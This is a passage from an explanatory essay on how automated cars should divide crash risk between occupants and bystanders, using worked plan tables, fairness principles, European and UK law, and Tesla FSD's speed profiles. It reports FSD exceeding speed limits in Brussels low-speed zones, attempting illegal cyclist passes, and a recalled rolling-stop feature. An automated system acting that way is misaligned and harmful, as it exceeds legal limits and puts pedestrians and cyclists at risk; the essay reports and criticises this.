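| Plan | Risk to occupants | Risk to others | Lateness | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for the van | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| B: edge out and pass slowly | 4 | 2 | 25 | 3.5 |
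| C: pass promptly | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D: swerve past | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| E: wait longer and pull away very gently | 2 | 1 | 45 | 1 |

On this imaginary street, passing the van faster protects the car's occupants because they spend less time facing oncoming traffic. But it gives less warning to someone stepping out from behind the van.

D is safer for the occupants, so C no longer dominates it and all five plans are non-dominated. As with the averaged driving scores discussed earlier, splitting an objective can add options to the front but never removes any.

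Suppose a passenger puts a weight of 10 on their own risk, 1 on both lateness and discomfort, and 0 on the risk to others. D has the lowest total at 33, compared with 38 for C and 47 for A, so a car that served only this passenger would choose D and swerve. If the risk to others also has a weight of 10, D's total rises to 133, the highest, and the car waits.

The split also shows who could object to each plan. Moving from A to C adds 8 crashes, and 5.5 of them hurt people who save no time. Moving from A to B adds 5 crashes, and only 1.5 of them hurt such people, so the passenger who benefits takes most of the added risk.

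This gives the designer a reason to choose B. A coin toss between A and C used to beat B on every objective, but its risk to others averages 3.25, compared with 2 for B. A weighted sum can now select B too. With a weight of 6 on risk to others and 1 on everything else, B has the lowest total at 44.5, compared with 45.5 for A and 47 for C. To use that weight, the designer would have to believe that a crash that hurts a bystander is six times as bad as one that hurts an occupant. That is a strong view, though one argument for it is that the occupants chose to make the trip.

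Comparing risks between people requires a common scale, which is easy to get wrong. In their separate risk scores for each road user, Wu and Lyu calculate the severity of a collision from the speed of impact multiplied by

m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the car and the other party. For a 1,500 kg car, this factor is 67 kg for a pedestrian and 1,154 kg for an ambulance. Even after the adjustment for vulnerability, hitting the ambulance counts nearly six times as much as hitting the pedestrian at the same speed. A designer who used these scores to find out who was worst off would therefore protect the ambulance crew before the pedestrian.

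### Fairness and the law

In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a trajectory planner that combines five principles for distributing risk: keep the total low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches. Passing close to the cyclist gives the occupants a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 6, while passing wide gives each of them a risk of 4. The close pass has the lower total, but the wide pass is more equal and better for the person worst off. Equality alone is a poor guide, because choosing by it would also favor a risk of 9 for each over the close pass, which is worse for both. Combining the principles requires weights that set how much risk to one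 person counts against risk to another.

The law partly settles which trade-offs the passenger may decide. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles forbid manufacturers to rank the lives of people inside the car above the lives of people outside it. A car that gave no weight to the risk to others would clearly break that rule.

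The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An overall safety standard doesn't specify how to divide risk between occupants and other people. If a human driver creates a risk of 5 for occupants and 5 for others, an automated car with risks of 1 and 8 is safer in total but more dangerous to people outside it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

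### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already lets drivers choose among driving styles in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. An early version had three styles: Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, the last two let the car roll through a stop sign without fully stopping, which is illegal in the US.

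In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 US cars and removed their rolling-stop feature with a software update. The feature had worked only at very low speed, at all-way stops where the car detected nobody else moving nearby, and Tesla knew of no crashes it had caused. So an owner's choice of driving style did not make it acceptable for the car to skip a full stop, even when the added risk was probably small.

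FSD now has five speed profiles, which Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, describes as follows:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
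| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Drivers used to set a maximum speed themselves. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead. No profile therefore lets a driver go faster without changing lanes more often. What each profile does also changes with software updates. Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the speed limit.

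On 3 August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum speed control "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. If the car learns from what drivers tolerate, it will also learn how much danger to other people those drivers tolerate, and the people in danger have no say.

Tesla owners remain liable for speeding tickets. One owner argued in Electrek (2026) that if Tesla wants drivers to be accountable for the car's speed, it should let them set it again. The complaint is fair, but it concerns only the owner and the company, and the danger to a pedestrian is the same whoever pays the ticket.

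### What Tesla has published about risk

Tesla does not appear to have published how each profile affects risk. *Article 39*, which Tesla prepared as evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with manual driving and breaks down collision rates by road type, control type and period, but not by speed profile. Neither an owner who switches from Standard to Mad Max nor other people on the road can look up how many extra crashes to expect for each minute saved.

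Tesla probably has enough data to detect large differences between the profiles. Its North American cars had more than 1,000 minor collisions with FSD active in 2025, although Tesla introduced the Sloth and Mad Max profiles only late that year. A fair comparison would have to allow for where and when people use each profile, since drivers might choose Mad Max mostly on empty roads. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison of FSD with manual driving has a similar problem, because it does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density.

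FSD did better overall. On non-highway roads, its rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But Tesla describes major collisions as events like airbag deployments and minor ones as events that nearly trigger the restraints. Both definitions depend on the forces on the car. When an 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 44 km/h, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h, which may be too little to meet either definition. The counts may therefore miss many of the collisions that matter most to people outside the car.

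### Speeding in Brussels

The Belgian road-safety group johanna.be tested FSD on streets where pedestrians and cyclists are especially exposed. In *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), it reports that the car broke the speed limit on 55% of the stretches it drove in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The car also broke the 20 km/h limit in 42% of residential zones and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. The group also found FSD generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

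Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* gives the counts behind these percentages: 16 of 29 stretches and 5 of 12 residential zones. The group drove one Model 3, running one software version, for about 400 km over three days in July. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all Teslas, but it shows that the problem exists.

In its summary, the group says the car averaged 44 km/h on the stretches where it broke the limit, and that a pedestrian hit at that speed is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. According to Carscoops, 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds on those stretches, so the comparison applies only if the car hits someone while at its fastest, without braking first.

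The driver had not asked the car to speed. It was in Standard mode, with the permitted margin above the speed limit set to zero. On about 90% of the stretches, the screen showed a limit that was too high, sometimes just after the car had recognized the 30 km/h sign. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved FSD in April 2026, says that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control, but staying in control is much harder when the car displays the wrong limit.

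The car did better in Tesla's own European tests, passing 196 of 199 on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. It failed a test only if the safety driver had to intervene. A driver who sees nobody nearby may not intervene when the car does 28 km/h in a 20 km/h zone, so both sets of results could be correct. Tesla's tests also took place in other cities and in the previous year.

Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. To support the request, Tesla examined 680 moments when the car was over the detected limit and found that the car was going faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in only 12. But Tesla included only moments with another vehicle nearby travelling in the same direction, which excludes a car alone on a street. The Belgian group found the highest speeds in free-flowing traffic.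 Matching the speed of other speeding cars also does not make pedestrians safer.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, called on the EU to reject two of Tesla FSD's speed functions in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the amount by which the car may exceed speed limits in Europe. In a 30 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 45 to 33 km/h. But if the software misreads the 30 km/h limit as 50, a 10% margin would still allow 55 km/h. A maximum speed set by the driver in km/h would not depend on the car reading the sign correctly.

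An EU committee was due to discuss approving Tesla's driving system for the whole bloc, but Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the meeting has moved to 15 December. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote then on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Who should choose the setting

Some people would let passengers choose freely within the law. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" with which passengers could set how much the car favours them over others in an unavoidable crash. Human drivers already make such choices, and a passenger on the way to an operation has good reasons to hurry that no regulator could foresee. But the law allows a wide range of risk. Both A and C could be legal, though C is 12 times as dangerous to others.

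Free choice can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose a fast mode gives its user 3 points and takes 5 points from another driver by adding danger. Each of two drivers gains 3 points by choosing the fast mode, whatever the other does, but if both choose it, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made this argument in 2017 for a mandatory setting in every car. Pedestrians are in a worse position than either driver because they bear the danger and have no mode to choose.

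Another position is to fix the level of safety and let the passenger decide only between comfort and time. If every mode had to pose exactly the same risk to others, the passenger would have little left to choose, because speed affects risk. A faster mode would have to save time in some other way, such as by taking a different route. A limit on risk is more practical. If the risk to others must not exceed 3, the passenger can still choose among A, B and E. B is the most dangerous of these for the occupants, but an adult travelling alone could reasonably accept that, as motorcyclists do. A parent with a child in the back seat would be accepting the risk for the child too, so the risk to occupants may also need a limit.

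The remaining position is that regulators or the public, who already set speed limits, should choose. They can consider people who will never own the car, but they depend on the manufacturer for data, and one setting can't suit every trip. Asking the public also doesn't give a clear answer. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs.

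The choice should probably be divided between a public body and the passenger. The public body should set the limits on risk to others, because a passenger can't consent on a cyclist's behalf. Within those limits, the passenger should decide how to trade an early arrival against a smooth ride, because they know best how much each is worth to them.

### From limits to a recorded choice

For the blocked lane, a car could apply this division as follows:

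1. Estimate the risk to occupants and to others separately for each plan.
2. Remove every plan that breaks the law or exceeds a limit owed to others. With a limit of 3 on the risk to others, C and D go.
3. Remove any dominated plans. A, B and E all stay.
4. Offer the rest to the passenger, or apply preferences that the passenger has already given. For example, "B cuts the chance of being late from 40% to 25%, but is riskier for you and for others."
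5. Record the options, the choice, the limit and who set it, and the exchange rate that the choice implies.

If the passenger picks B over A, 10 million manoeuvres would result in 1.5 million fewer late arrivals, but 1.5 more crashes that hurt people outside the car and 3.5 more that hurt occupants. The record would show one extra crash that hurts someone outside the car for every million late arrivals avoided.

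After a crash, investigators could use the record to see who was responsible for what. The public body is responsible for the limit, the manufacturer for the estimates and for keeping the car within the limit, and the passenger for choosing among the options. A passenger who saw the wrong figures should not be responsible for the result. The current rules for Tesla's system, by contrast, make the driver responsible for everything the car does.

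The records would also show how risks add up on a street, since a limit on each manoeuvre does not cap the total danger there. If 500 cars a day meet a van on the street and all choose B, they will hurt someone outside the car about once every 27 years, compared with about once every 110 years if they all choose A. No single passenger can see that difference, but a city with the records could see it and lower the limit for that street.
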